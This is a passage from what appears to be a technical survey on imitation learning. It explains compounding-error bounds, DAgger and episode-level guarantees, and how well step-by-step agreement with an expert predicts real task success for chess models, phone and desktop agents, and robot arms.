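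Ross and Bagnell's method, AggreVaTe, measures the cost of a disagreement directly. The learned policy acts until a random moment, tries one action, and then hands control to the expert. The costs that follow give an estimate of that action's cost. This requires an expert who can take over at any time and a setting where trying bad actions is safe.

Measuring the cost can also take many runs. If chance made the delivery robot's return vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, distinguishing a cost of 0.1 from zero would take about 80,000 runs for each of the two actions. A few runs would reveal the 100-point cost at the junction. Rough estimates are therefore often good enough to find the critical decisions, and Ross and Bagnell argue that even a crude penalty for driving off the cliff could improve a policy. Rough estimates are much less useful for showing that a long series of small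 disagreements is harmless.

When an expert network supplies only probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its value. This measures how consistently the expert chooses an action, which may have little to do with how much the choice affects the outcome. If an expert chooses one of two equally good buttons 99% of the time, the state gets a weight of ln 0.99 − ln 0.01, or about 4.6, although a mismatch there does no harm.

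Even exact action values can identify the wrong decision as the mistake, because they measure what happens if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and Bagnell imagine a choice between a short road along a cliff, which the expert drives safely, and a longer road with no cliff. The expert's action values therefore count taking the long road as a mistake. But if the learned policy cannot stay on the narrow road, the long one is the right choice for it. The lemma still gives the correct total, since the fall appears as a cost further along the short road, but a tester who looked only at the cost of each decision would not see that the policy should have avoided that road.

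Low losses also don't mean that a policy resembles the expert, as policy Z shows. Someone who wants to imitate a fallible expert should compare the policy's losses with the expert's instead of minimising them.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, compare the average loss of human players with that of two models trained to imitate them, one of which receives the players' clock times. Humans lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had more than half their time left and 136 when they had less than 5%. In the positions with less than 5% left, moves sampled from the model without the clock lost 14.9 centipawns less than the humans' moves, so it played too well to match them. The model with the clock came within 1.4 centipawns of the human average. It also blundered at nearly the human rate in these positions, 11.4% compared with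 11.6%, while the model without the clock blundered in 9.5%. The two models' move-matching scores there differed by only about 2.4 percentage points, 59.1% and 56.6%, and would not have shown which model was too strong. A model can match the average loss without matching the moves, since two players can both lose 136 centipawns per move by blundering in entirely different positions.

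## Which states are compared, and how small errors grow

In most tasks, a policy that acts slightly differently from its expert soon meets different states. A tester can therefore measure agreement on two sets of states:

expert-state agreement = Σₛ d_E(s) × P(match in s)

own-state agreement = Σₛ d_π(s) × P(match in s)

Here d_E(s) is how often the expert visits state s, and d_π(s) is how often the learned policy visits it. Held-out tests measure expert-state agreement. Measuring own-state agreement requires running the learned policy and finding out what the expert would have done in each state it reached.

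*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a racing game in which a linear model learned to steer from recordings of a person driving. The model's error was about the same on held-out images as on training images, so it wasn't overfitting, and a linear model was adequate for the task. Yet the car failed three or four times per lap, however much training data the model had. A small steering error moved the car toward the edge of the road, where the images were unlike most of the training images, and this made further errors more likely. The person rarely drove near the edge, so the held-out images hardly tested the model there.

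### How a 1% error rate can lose a third of the reward

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much such errors can cost. Suppose an episode has T decisions, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and the expert is deterministic. If a policy chooses a different action in a share ε of the expert's states, it loses at most T²ε points compared with the expert. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal version of the argument, which follows the policy to its first mistake:

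1. Until its first mismatch, the policy does exactly what the expert would do, so it is still in a state that the expert would reach.
2. The probability that the first mismatch comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the policy's error rate on the expert's states at that step.
3. After that mismatch, the policy may lose every remaining point, T − t + 1 in all, including the current one.
4. The expected loss is at most Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T. No multiplier is larger than T, and the error rates add up to Tε, so the total is at most T²ε.

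With ε = 1% and T = 100, the bound is 100 points, which is everything the expert could earn. A policy that always makes a fatal mistake at the first step does lose all 100 points. It still has 99% held-out agreement if it matches the expert in the other 99 states of each recording.

If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the loss depends on whether the policy can recover. Suppose a task has 100 steps worth one point each, and the policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step. The first mistake comes at step t with probability 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1). If it loses the points for that step and every later one, it loses 101 − t points, and the expected loss is about 37 points. If each mistake loses only one point and the policy recovers by the next step, the expected loss is 1 point. Held-out agreement is 99% in both cases.

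| Decisions per run | Points lost without recovery | Points lost with immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

If the policy cannot recover from an error, doubling a short run from 10 to 20 decisions nearly quadruples the loss. The growth slows in long runs because the loss is already close to its maximum.

Most tasks fall between these extremes. Bagnell suggests reading T as an *effective* horizon, meaning how long the effects of one mistake can last. If a policy recovered from any mistakes at the end of every block of ten decisions, a run of 100 decisions would lose about 5 points instead of 37.

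Own-state agreement can distinguish the two extremes. A policy that mismatches at every step after its first mistake agrees with the expert in only 63% of the states it visits, compared with 99% for a policy that recovers at once. But the measure fails in cases like the car that drives off a cliff, where the expert's choice after the fall is easy to match. The policy then makes at most one mismatch per run, or 0.63 on average, so its own-state agreement is 99.4%. This is higher than its held-out score, but the policy still loses 37 points.

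### When a bound is tight

T²ε is only an upper bound on the loss, so Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to examples where the loss does grow with the square of T. In one, which they credit to Kääriäinen, a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It receives the correct previous item in training but its own previous prediction in testing. For ε = 1% and T = 100, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one for a model that always receives the correct previous item.

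These examples show that a policy with a low error rate can do badly, but not that training will produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues found that behaviour cloning loses nothing on Ross and Bagnell's imitation learning example after seeing a single demonstration. The example still shows that a tester who knows only the held-out score cannot rule out a large loss.

The T²ε argument also relies on a deterministic expert. In the same year, Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, proved bounds that cover random experts too. They allow infinitely many states but only finitely many actions, and the error rate must be at most ε at every time step, not just on average. If each state is worth between 0 and 1 point, a deterministic policy loses at most

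2√ε × T² points compared with any expert, and also at most

4εT³ + Δ points, where Δ is how far the expert's own return falls short of the best possible.

The square root comes from splitting the states into two groups. In the first, the expert takes the policy's action with probability at least 1 − ε₁, and in the second it takes that action less often. The policy can lose up to ε₁T² points in the first group and (ε/ε₁)T² in the second, and the sum of these bounds is smallest when ε₁ = √ε.

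The bound for a good expert has no square root because a mismatch with such an expert is often harmless. Syed and Schapire give the example of an optimal expert who flips a coin between two actions in every state. Any deterministic policy that takes one of those two actions in each state disagrees with the expert half the time. But both actions must be optimal because the expert is optimal, so the policy performs as well as the expert.

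Both results are upper bounds, and they are far too loose to be useful at realistic error rates. With ε = 1% and T = 100, the bounds are 2,000 and 40,000 points, but at most 100 points can be lost. They become informative only when ε falls below 1/(4T²), which for T = 100 is one mismatch in 40,000 decisions. At one mismatch in four million, the bounds are 10 points for any expert and 1 + Δ for a good one. A chess model that matches 57% of human moves has a mismatch rate of 43%, which is far too high for the theorems to tie its score to its playing strength.

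### DAgger as a way of measuring

To measure own-state agreement, a tester needs the expert's choices in states missing from the expert's recordings. DAgger, the training method that Bastani and colleagues adapted for their decision trees, collects these choices. In each round, the policy performs the task while the expert only names the action it would have taken in each state. Comparing these answers with the policy's actions gives the own-state agreement. The score applies to the policy that performed the task, not to the next one, which has trained on the answers. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, base their analysis on the same quantity, a policy's expected disagreement with the expert over the states the policy visits.

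Ross and colleagues also describe a version in which the expert makes some decisions during early rollouts, so that a poor policy doesn't waste labels on states that later policies will never reach. Agreement in those rounds is measured on states that the expert and the policy reached together, so it doesn't show how well the policy would match the expert when acting alone.

If a policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε′ of the states it visits, a run of T steps contains Tε′ mismatches on average. If each mismatch reduces the score by at most u points when the expert takes over afterwards, the performance difference lemma bounds the total loss at uTε′. When the expert can correct any mistake immediately, u is about 1, so a policy with a 1% error rate over 100 steps loses at most about 1 point. In the cliff example, u is 100 and ε′ is 0.63%, so the bound is 63 points, above the actual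 loss of 37. High agreement in the states the policy visits is therefore reassuring only if each mistake can lose only a few points.

After roughly uT rounds, DAgger is guaranteed to have produced at least one policy that loses at most uTε_N points plus a constant. Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any available policy could achieve over the states from all the rounds. This version of the guarantee assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex training loss. The good policy may not be the last one, so Ross and colleagues choose among the policies with a validation test.

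The guarantee is weak if the model is too simple to copy the expert, since ε_N then stays high. Li and Zhang separate the loss into a part that depends on how well the available policies can fit the expert and a part that comes from imperfect learning. More labels reduce only the second part. Their method for discrete actions works with any class of policies if the learner can sample from a distribution covering all the states those policies might reach. Such a distribution may be hard to obtain in a complicated environment.

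In Bagnell's racing game, DAgger cut failures from three or four per lap to almost none, using the same number of examples from the teacher. The new examples came from places where the policy had gone wrong, such as the edge of the road, and showed how to get back.

### Experts who cannot answer reliably

DAgger needs a safe place to run a half-trained policy and an expert who can judge any state the policy reaches. A chess engine can judge any position, but a human can't always judge every state, and wrong answers lower both the agreement score and the quality of the training data.

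A person who names steering actions while the policy drives doesn't feel the car respond, so they may choose different actions than they would at the wheel. A chess player given a position from a model's game didn't play the moves that led to it. Move history improved the predictions of the human-play models described earlier, which suggests that players who had reached the position themselves might choose differently. On a phone, an agent may have changed a setting several screens ago, and someone who sees only the current screen can't know whether to undo it.

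The expert is often unavailable. For example, nobody can ask thousands of anonymous players from 2022 what they would have done in new positions. A tester could ask other players with similar ratings, but this changes the expert as well as the states. People's choices may also vary more in unfamiliar positions, which would make the agreement ceiling lower on the policy's states than on the recorded ones.

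Some methods collect recoveries without asking the expert about the policy's states. Li and Zhang describe DART, which adds random disturbances to the expert's actions during the demonstrations so that the recordings show the expert correcting small errors. DART performs comparably to DAgger, but the disturbed states still come from the expert's runs, so agreement on them only approximates own-state agreement. In other systems, the expert watches the policy and takes over when it gets into trouble. Agreement on those interventions alone would probably underestimate agreement over the policy's whole run, because the expert didn't intervene where things were going well.

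### How many demonstrations the worst case requires

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues instead ask how far the return of a policy trained on N demonstrations falls below the expert's. They consider tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and allow the expert to follow a different rule at each step.

If the expert is deterministic, behaviour cloning can copy its action in every state that appears in the recordings. Mismatches then occur only in states that no demonstration reached at that step. A state that the expert reaches with probability p is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N. Its expected contribution to the error rate is p(1 − p)^N, which is always below 1/N. Adding up all the states gives an error rate of at most |S|/N, and putting this into the T²ε bound gives a loss of at most

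|S|T² / N

up to a constant factor. With 50 states and 100 steps, guaranteeing an expected loss of about 1 point would take around 500,000 demonstrations if the constant were 1. With 200 steps, it would take two million. For random experts, the upper bound has an extra factor of log N.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. For every learning method, there is a task on which it loses at least |S|T²/N, up to a constant factor. This holds even if the learner can query the expert throughout N episodes, as DAgger does. In the tasks they construct, the learner sometimes reaches a state it has never seen, where the expert's answers about other states don't help. It has to guess, and a wrong guess may lose the reward for the rest of the episode.

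The result shows that no method can avoid the quadratic loss on every task, but, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, behaviour cloning may still do worse than DAgger on ordinary tasks. Li and Zhang cite earlier proofs that a learner that can query the expert needs much less data when the expert can recover from any mistake with little extra loss. The tasks in the worst-case proof do not allow such recovery.

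Knowing how the environment responds to actions also helps, even without questioning the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method that uses this knowledge. It copies the expert in the recorded states, and elsewhere it chooses actions that make the distribution of states it visits resemble the expert's. For a deterministic expert, its loss is at most of order |S|T^1.5/N, which at T = 100 is one-tenth of the bound for behaviour cloning, ignoring constants. They also prove a lower limit of order |S|T/N for this setting, so their results leave open whether another method could do better.

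### Counting whole episodes

An error rate of 1% over 100 steps means an average of one mismatch per expert run, but the possible loss depends on how the mismatches are distributed across runs. If every run contains one, every rollout may go wrong. If one run in 100 contains 100 mismatches and the others contain none, the policy behaves exactly like the expert in 99% of runs and can lose at most 1% of the largest possible return. T²ε is 100 points in both cases.

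A better guide to the possible loss is q, the share of the expert's episodes in which the policy would mismatch at least once. If the expert and the policy are both deterministic and an episode's return lies between 0 and R, the policy loses at most qR, a bound with no factor of T.

The number of demonstrations needed to make q small doesn't have to depend on T either. Suppose the trainer has a list of a million possible policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks one that fits all of 1,000 recorded episodes perfectly. A policy with q = 1.7% would fit all 1,000 by luck with probability 0.983^1000, or about 4 in 100 million. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any policy with a q of 1.7% or more fits them all is less than 4%. So the chosen policy almost certainly loses less than 1.7% of R, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000. For K candidates and an allowed failure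 probability δ, the general bound is

loss ≤ R × ln(K/δ) / N

Training with log loss, the −ln π(a | s) penalty of behaviour cloning, can avoid the quadratic growth. Added up over an episode, the penalties equal −ln of the probability that the policy would make all the expert's choices in the states of that episode. Minimising log loss therefore fits whole episodes, even though the loss is calculated step by step. It also works for random experts, whose choices no deterministic policy can fit perfectly, but in general the guaranteed loss then shrinks as 1/√N instead of 1/N. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) cites Foster and colleagues (2024) and Rajaraman and colleagues for proofs that imitation learning can match an expert's average return efficiently.

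The bound avoids quadratic growth only under several conditions. The expert's policy must be among the candidates. If every step can earn up to 1 point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the policy also has a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates multiplies with every step, so ln K also grows in proportion to T and the bound becomes quadratic. With a million possible rules at each of 100 steps, ln K is about 1,380, so 1,000 demonstrations would guarantee nothing. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a separate rule for each step, so their quadratic worst case doesn't contradict the bound above.

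A tester can estimate q, the share of episodes that contain a mismatch, directly from held-out episodes. If 20 of 1,000 contain one, the estimate is 2%. This doesn't require counting the policies that a large neural network could represent, which nobody can usefully do. q is most informative when the expert is nearly deterministic and few alternatives are valid. Almost every chess game contains a mismatch, and an agent could complete every phone task by its own route and still have a q of 100%.

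### Discrete actions made from continuous ones

A policy that outputs a continuous action, such as a steering angle, is nearly always slightly off, whereas a policy with discrete actions can choose exactly the right one most of the time. In an unstable system, a deviation might double at every step, so that an error of one millimetre grows to about a metre in ten steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent this. This worst case applies to every learning method if the system may be unstable.

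Many developers avoid continuous outputs by dividing the range of each control into bins, as the researchers in the 1992 flight experiment did. A policy can then match the expert's bin in every state and still make a rounding error at every step. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives an upper bound on the combined effect of rounding and limited data when a policy is trained on such actions with log loss. The bound is quadratic in the length of the task and requires stable dynamics and a policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with the state. The paper's lower bounds generally match it, so log loss doesn't remove the quadratic growth in this setting. The analysis also supports using simple bins over learned groupings of actions, especially when the expert is deterministic.

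### The same average with a different spread

These bounds all concern average return, and a policy can match an expert's average while taking very different risks. Suppose an expert wants to finish a two-round game with exactly one point. The first round gives 0 or 1 at random. In the second, the expert takes a guaranteed point after a 0 and declines it after a 1, so the total is always 1. If a policy's state leaves out the score, its second-round state is the same in both cases. A policy that copies the expert's overall frequencies then takes the point half the time. Its average is also 1, but it finishes with 0, 1 or 2 points with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

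Lazzati and Metelli prove that policies which ignore the past can have this problem in tasks with as few as three decisions. Their version of behaviour cloning rounds the reward collected so far to a grid and adds it to the state. The trainer must therefore know the reward function, but people often use imitation learning to avoid specifying one. In the example, adding the score raises the highest possible agreement in the second round from 50% to 100%.

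## How well agreement predicts success in practice

The guarantees in the previous section are vacuous at the agreement rates that most real policies reach. Yet phone agents that match fewer than 60% of recorded actions still complete a useful share of their tasks. We therefore mostly have to measure how well agreement predicts success, although one further bound helps explain why the measurements differ so much.

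### A bound that credits unrecorded actions

Yang and colleagues prove a bound for phone and web agents that allows for valid actions the demonstrator did not choose. If J is the probability that the agent completes a task, then

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps. M is the agent's expected agreement on the expert's states, meaning the average probability it gives to the demonstrated action. η is the average probability it gives to the other valid actions, so 1 − M − η is the probability of a mistake. C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the agent visits a state to how often that state occurs in the expert's recordings.

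If every failed task contains at least one invalid action, the probability of failure is at most the sum of the probabilities of an invalid action at each step. On the expert's states, the agent takes an invalid action with average probability 1 − M − η. The agent may visit the states where it errs up to C times as often as the expert does. Over H steps, the probability of failure is therefore at most H × C × (1 − M − η).

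Suppose an agent agrees with the expert on 60% of steps in ten-step tasks, and C = 1. If the agent chooses other valid actions 35% of the time, it errs on 5% of steps and completes at least 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50% of tasks. If it never chooses other valid actions (η = 0), it errs on 40% of steps, and the formula gives a lower bound of −3, which is too low to be informative. The 50% guarantee also depends heavily on C and falls to zero if C is 2.

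Even C = 1 is an optimistic assumption under Yang and colleagues' definition, which compares the agent's states at each step with the expert's states pooled across all steps. If every task takes exactly ten steps and the state includes the history so far, each state can occur at only one step, and it is ten times as common at that step as in the pool. C is then at least 10 even for a perfect copy of the expert, and the bound contains H², like the quadratic bound in the previous section. Pooling the agent's states too removes the extra factor, and the argument still works because it depends only on the total over all steps. C = 1 then means that the agent meets each state as often overall as the expert does.

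The bound rests on three assumptions, all of which can fail on a real device:

- Every failure involves an invalid action. But an agent can run out of steps while taking valid detours, and Wang and colleagues found that network delays and CAPTCHA dialogs changed the outcome of some live runs.
- The agent never reaches a state that is missing from the expert's distribution. This conflicts with the case the bound was designed for, because a valid action that no demonstrator took will often open a screen that no demonstrator saw.
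- The demonstrated action is valid, which is untrue of some AndroidControl labels.

The formula also gives only a lower bound on the success rate. An agent that recovers from its mistakes can complete far more tasks than the bound guarantees, so low agreement does not imply low success. The bound is most useful for comparing policies with about the same C and η, where a higher M means a higher guaranteed success rate. If C or η varies between policies, the one with the higher agreement may have the lower guarantee.

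### Checkpoints from the same training run

C and η are most likely to stay similar when the policies are successive versions of one model. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, rewarding them mainly for matching recorded actions. Some runs included a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The researchers compared each checkpoint's step accuracy on AndroidControl with its success rate on AndroidWorld, a set of live phone tasks.

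Across all checkpoints, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76, where 1 would mean the points lie on a rising straight line. It was 0.89 for the runs with the penalty and 0.63 for those without it. Rank correlations, which compare only the order of the checkpoints, were 0.83 with the penalty and 0.53 without it.

The published p-values imply only about 14 checkpoints in each group. With so few, the 95% intervals run from roughly 0.68 to 0.96 with the penalty and from 0.15 to 0.87 without it. They would be wider if they accounted for the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints. The study is therefore better evidence that agreement and success rise together than that the penalty strengthens the link.

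Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect an effect. They prove that keeping the policy close to its starting point limits both C and η. But the limit on C is too loose to be useful, because its formula divides by the frequency of the rarest recorded state. For example, if tasks have ten steps, the divergence is at most 0.001 in every state, and the rarest state makes up one in 10,000 of those recorded, C can grow by about 4,500 without exceeding the limit.

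The penalty had a clearer effect on the scores themselves. Without it, the reward on the training data kept rising while held-out step accuracy and live success fell. Someone who tracked agreement only on the training data would have kept a worse model.

### Small differences per step, large differences per task

Wang and colleagues report that success on live desktop tasks follows a power law in step accuracy, which means that success is proportional to accuracy raised to some fixed power k. Their step test, AgentNetBench, accepts several actions per step. They publish both scores for five systems, with a limit of 15 steps per live task:

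| System | Step accuracy | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

A power law is plausible because a task requires several correct actions in a row. If a task has ten independent steps, raising the chance of getting each one right from 67% to 79% increases the success rate from 1.8% to 9.5%, about fivefold.

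OpenCUA-32B completed nearly seven times as many tasks as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which corresponds to a k of about 11.5. This k can't be the number of actions the agent must get right, because 0.791 to the power of 11.5 is 6.7%, and OpenCUA-32B completed 29.7% of tasks. Agents can recover from some errors, and the live tasks differ from the recorded ones.

Five systems are also too few to establish the shape of a curve, especially because they fall into two groups. The two general-purpose models complete under 5% of tasks, and the three systems built for computer use complete 24% to 30%. Within the second group, step accuracy varies by 6 points and success by less than 6, and one system has higher step accuracy than another but completes fewer tasks.

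That reversal may be chance, since OpenCUA-7B's three live runs ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. It may also reflect training data, because the OpenCUA models trained on recordings from the same collection as the step test, which Wang and colleagues say raised their scores on it relative to the other models. Another possible reason is that OpenAI's agent was much better at ending a task at the right moment, matching 80.0% of the recorded endings compared with 44.3% for OpenCUA-7B. Endings make up less than 8% of the test's steps, but an agent has to end every live task.

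Wang and colleagues expect step accuracy and live task success to be related when the step limit is low, because agents then have little time to recover from a bad first choice. In their results, OpenCUA-72B's success rate was 7.8 percentage points higher than Claude 4 Sonnet's with a limit of 15 steps, but only 1.0 point higher with a limit of 50. Each model's step accuracy on recorded states would be the same under either limit.

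Live success also varies from run to run. Wang and colleagues ran one of their smaller models 16 times on the same tasks, with random sampling turned off and only minor differences in the starting conditions, such as the system date. It completed 20.1% of tasks on a single attempt, but 38.6% at least once in the 16 attempts. No measure taken from recorded states could predict this variation.

*UItron* provides a comparison in which the recorded and live tests both used popular Chinese phone apps:

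| Model | Step accuracy | Recorded tasks matched in full | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

The recorded tasks averaged five steps. Raising each model's step accuracy to the fifth power gives 28%, 39% and 42%, close to the share of tasks that each model matched in full. The models also rank in the same order in the live apps.

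With only 86 live tasks, however, the 10-point gap between the two UItron models could easily be due to chance. The live scores also come from versions that had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, while the recorded scores come from versions without it. The table is better evidence for the ranking than for how much success changes with step accuracy.

### Comparing similar models and different ones

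Agreement tracks performance most closely when the policies differ in only one or two ways. Monroe and colleagues trained four small chess networks on the same self-play games from the engine Leela Chess Zero. The networks differed mainly in how they represented the relative positions of squares. They then played each other without searching ahead.

| Network | Parameters | Engine moves matched | Elo, relative to the first |
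|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position codes | 3.7 million | 56.6% | 0 |
| Adaptive codes, small | 2.5 million | 57.0% | −4 |
| Relative position codes | 3.7 million | 57.5% | 40 |
| Adaptive codes | 4.0 million | 58.5% | 83 |

The most accurate network matched 1.9 percentage points more moves than the least accurate and was 83 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 62% against it. Ranking the networks by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by strength, except that the small adaptive network was 4 Elo points weaker than a less accurate one, a difference well within the 18-point margin of error.

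Several conditions helped agreement predict success here. The networks trained on the same data for the same number of steps, and the test used 1.4 million positions, enough to detect differences of a few tenths of a point. The expert was also an engine that used search and was far stronger than the networks copying it, so matching it more closely should usually improve a player. In contrast, the human-trained network compared with AlphaGo Zero copied amateurs, and a program could beat it by departing from human moves.

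An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls and colleagues, 2023), found a similar relationship in video games. The researchers trained policies by behaviour cloning on several Atari games and on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. As they used more computing power, the prediction loss fell and the average return rose smoothly, and the two were strongly correlated. This result is about log-likelihood rather than the share of matching actions, and it covers only policies trained by the same method.

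The relationship is much weaker when the systems have little in common. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, three agents had almost the same step accuracy on the corrected AndroidControl labels:

| Agent | Step accuracy | Live phone tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a separate model to locate buttons | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with the same locating model | 57.5% | 37.4% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |

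The difference between 42.6% and 25.2% is too large to be chance on a test of about 115 tasks. GPT-4o, which wasn't trained on these demonstrations for the experiment, may have more often chosen valid actions that the demonstrators had not taken, or it may have recovered better from mistakes. Step accuracy on recorded screens can't show which explanation is right.

The correlation also depends on the range of scores. Yang and colleagues report step accuracy and live success for 17 systems, with step accuracies from 36% to 64%. The correlation between the two measures is 0.84 across all 17 systems, but −0.34 among the eight with step accuracies between 50% and 60%. Eight systems are too few to show that the relationship turns negative, but a buyer choosing among them would have learned little from their step accuracies. A wide range includes models that can barely operate a phone, which almost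 any sensible test would rank below the best ones.

A change in training can raise a model's live success while lowering its step-by-step agreement with the expert. Yang and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on demonstrations with written reasoning before each action. They then added copies of the same examples without the reasoning and gave more weight to the words that specified the action. Step accuracy on AndroidControl fell from 45.7% to 44.5%, but live success rose from 5.2% to 13.0%. The share of steps matched by at least one of four sampled answers also rose, from 59.8% to 64.6%, so in this case the more lenient score was the better indicator of live success.

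In another experiment, Yang and colleagues removed the written reasoning from both training and testing of the final 3-billion-parameter model. Step accuracy dropped by 7 points on AndroidControl and rose by 0.7 points on a test of recorded websites. Live success on phones fell by about half, from 25.2% to 12.2%. They conclude that reasoning matters most in live environments, where the agent must handle situations unlike those in its training data.

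*UItron* shows that a large lead in agreement on one test may come with only a small lead in task success on another. Given broad instructions, its largest model matched 92.4% of AndroidControl's recorded actions, 17.7 points more than UI-TARS-72B's 74.7%. On OSWorld, a set of 369 live desktop tasks, it completed 24.9% and UI-TARS-72B completed 22.7%, a difference of about eight tasks.

The change from phones to desktops probably explains much of this. UItron may also have learned the AndroidControl annotators' habits and errors, which would not help on a desktop.

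### When more data improves both measures

In two robot studies, the controls were continuous, so the researchers measured the error in each action instead of counting matches. Lower error means closer agreement with the expert, so a negative correlation between error and success means that policies closer to the expert tend to succeed more often.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to make a small robot arm pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Each learned from 12 to 200 demonstrations. Cowling scored 82 trained policies on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the outcomes of 930 attempts by the real arm.

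Within each kind of policy, lower error went with higher success, with rank correlations ranging from −0.23 to −0.88. But more demonstrations reduce error and increase success, so the two could be correlated even if error added no information beyond the number of demonstrations. Cowling tested this by simulating what the correlation would be if success depended only on the number of demonstrations. For a policy called ACT, the simulated correlation was −0.89, almost exactly the observed −0.88. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations with different random seeds, the correlation between error and success disappeared.

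A correlation that comes from comparing policies trained on 12 demonstrations with policies trained on 200 doesn't help anyone choose between two policies that each learned from 100. The other results in this section may have the same problem. The phone checkpoints differed in training time and model size, and the video-game policies differed in computing power. Any of these could raise agreement and success together. A tester could apply Cowling's check by comparing only policies of the same size, with the same data and training time.

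Error was an even worse predictor of success when comparing different kinds of policy. After 200 demonstrations, policies with lower error tended to succeed less often, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success across five training set-ups. The policy with the lowest error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Part of this reversal arose because Cowling scored Diffusion Policy on the next 24 actions and ACT on the next 100, and errors are larger for actions further in the future.

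*WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger experiment in simulation. It trained robot policies of five sizes on five amounts of data, twice for each combination, and tested the 50 policies in about 350,000 attempts at kitchen tasks. Going from 50 to 2,900 demonstrations per task cut prediction error by 47% to 57%, depending on model size, and raised success by 33 to 39 points.

Making the model larger had less consistent effects. The table compares the smallest model, with 44 million parameters, and a model with 219 million, averaged over the two training runs:

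| Demonstrations per task | Larger model's reduction in error | Larger model's lead in success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 6.3 points |
| 2,900 | 23% | 5.7 points |

The larger model's advantage in prediction more than quadrupled, but its advantage in completing tasks did not grow. *WorldToken* suggests that the data may lack variety, since the simulator creates new demonstrations by transforming a fixed set of human ones. A larger model can learn the repeated patterns more precisely, which improves its predictions on held-out demonstrations because they contain the same patterns. The extra precision may help little when the robot's own actions take it into situations unlike those in the demonstrations.

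### Failures that no recording contains

Cowling also found why the policy with the lowest error almost never succeeded. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its resting position. A person demonstrating a task always starts moving eventually, so held-out demonstrations cannot include an attempt in which the arm stays still throughout.

Two of the other policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, show how much this one failure can hide. Cowling scored both over the next 50 actions, so their errors are comparable:

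| After 200 demonstrations | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Success in all attempts | 38% | 73% |
| Success in attempts where the arm moved | 71% | 73% |

Once the arm had moved, the two policies were about equally good, as expected from their errors. Almost all of the difference in overall success came from attempts in which SmolVLA failed to start moving the arm. Across all the SmolVLA policies, error had a rank correlation of −0.81 with success among attempts that had started, but only −0.18 with how often the arm started. Four versions of SmolVLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations started 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, although their errors differed by only about 1%.

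The demonstrations seem to have contributed to the problem. Many began with a pause before the person moved the arm. When Cowling removed these pauses from Diffusion Policy's training data, the policy's successes rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. Its error on held-out demonstrations looked slightly worse, if anything.

Cowling recommends reporting failures to start and success after starting as separate results. The same approach would help with other kinds of agent. If a program always gets stuck at one point, a tester can start it just past that point and see whether agreement predicts success on the rest of the task.

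The choice of offline measure also affects the conclusion. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by repairing deliberately corrupted demonstrations, and their training loss measures how well they do this. As training continued, that loss on held-out demonstrations rose to between two and five times its initial value, while the error of the actions they produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping when the held-out loss began to rise would have meant stopping at the first checkpoint. Similarly, when a policy with discrete actions becomes overconfident, its log-likelihood may fall even as its most probable action matches the expert more often.

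Loss on the training demonstrations was misleading for comparing policies trained on different amounts of data, because lower loss tended to go with lower success. Policies trained on only 12 demonstrations memorised them almost perfectly, so they had the lowest training loss, but they also had the lowest success. For ACT, the rank correlation between training loss and success was +0.86.

### When nobody can measure the return

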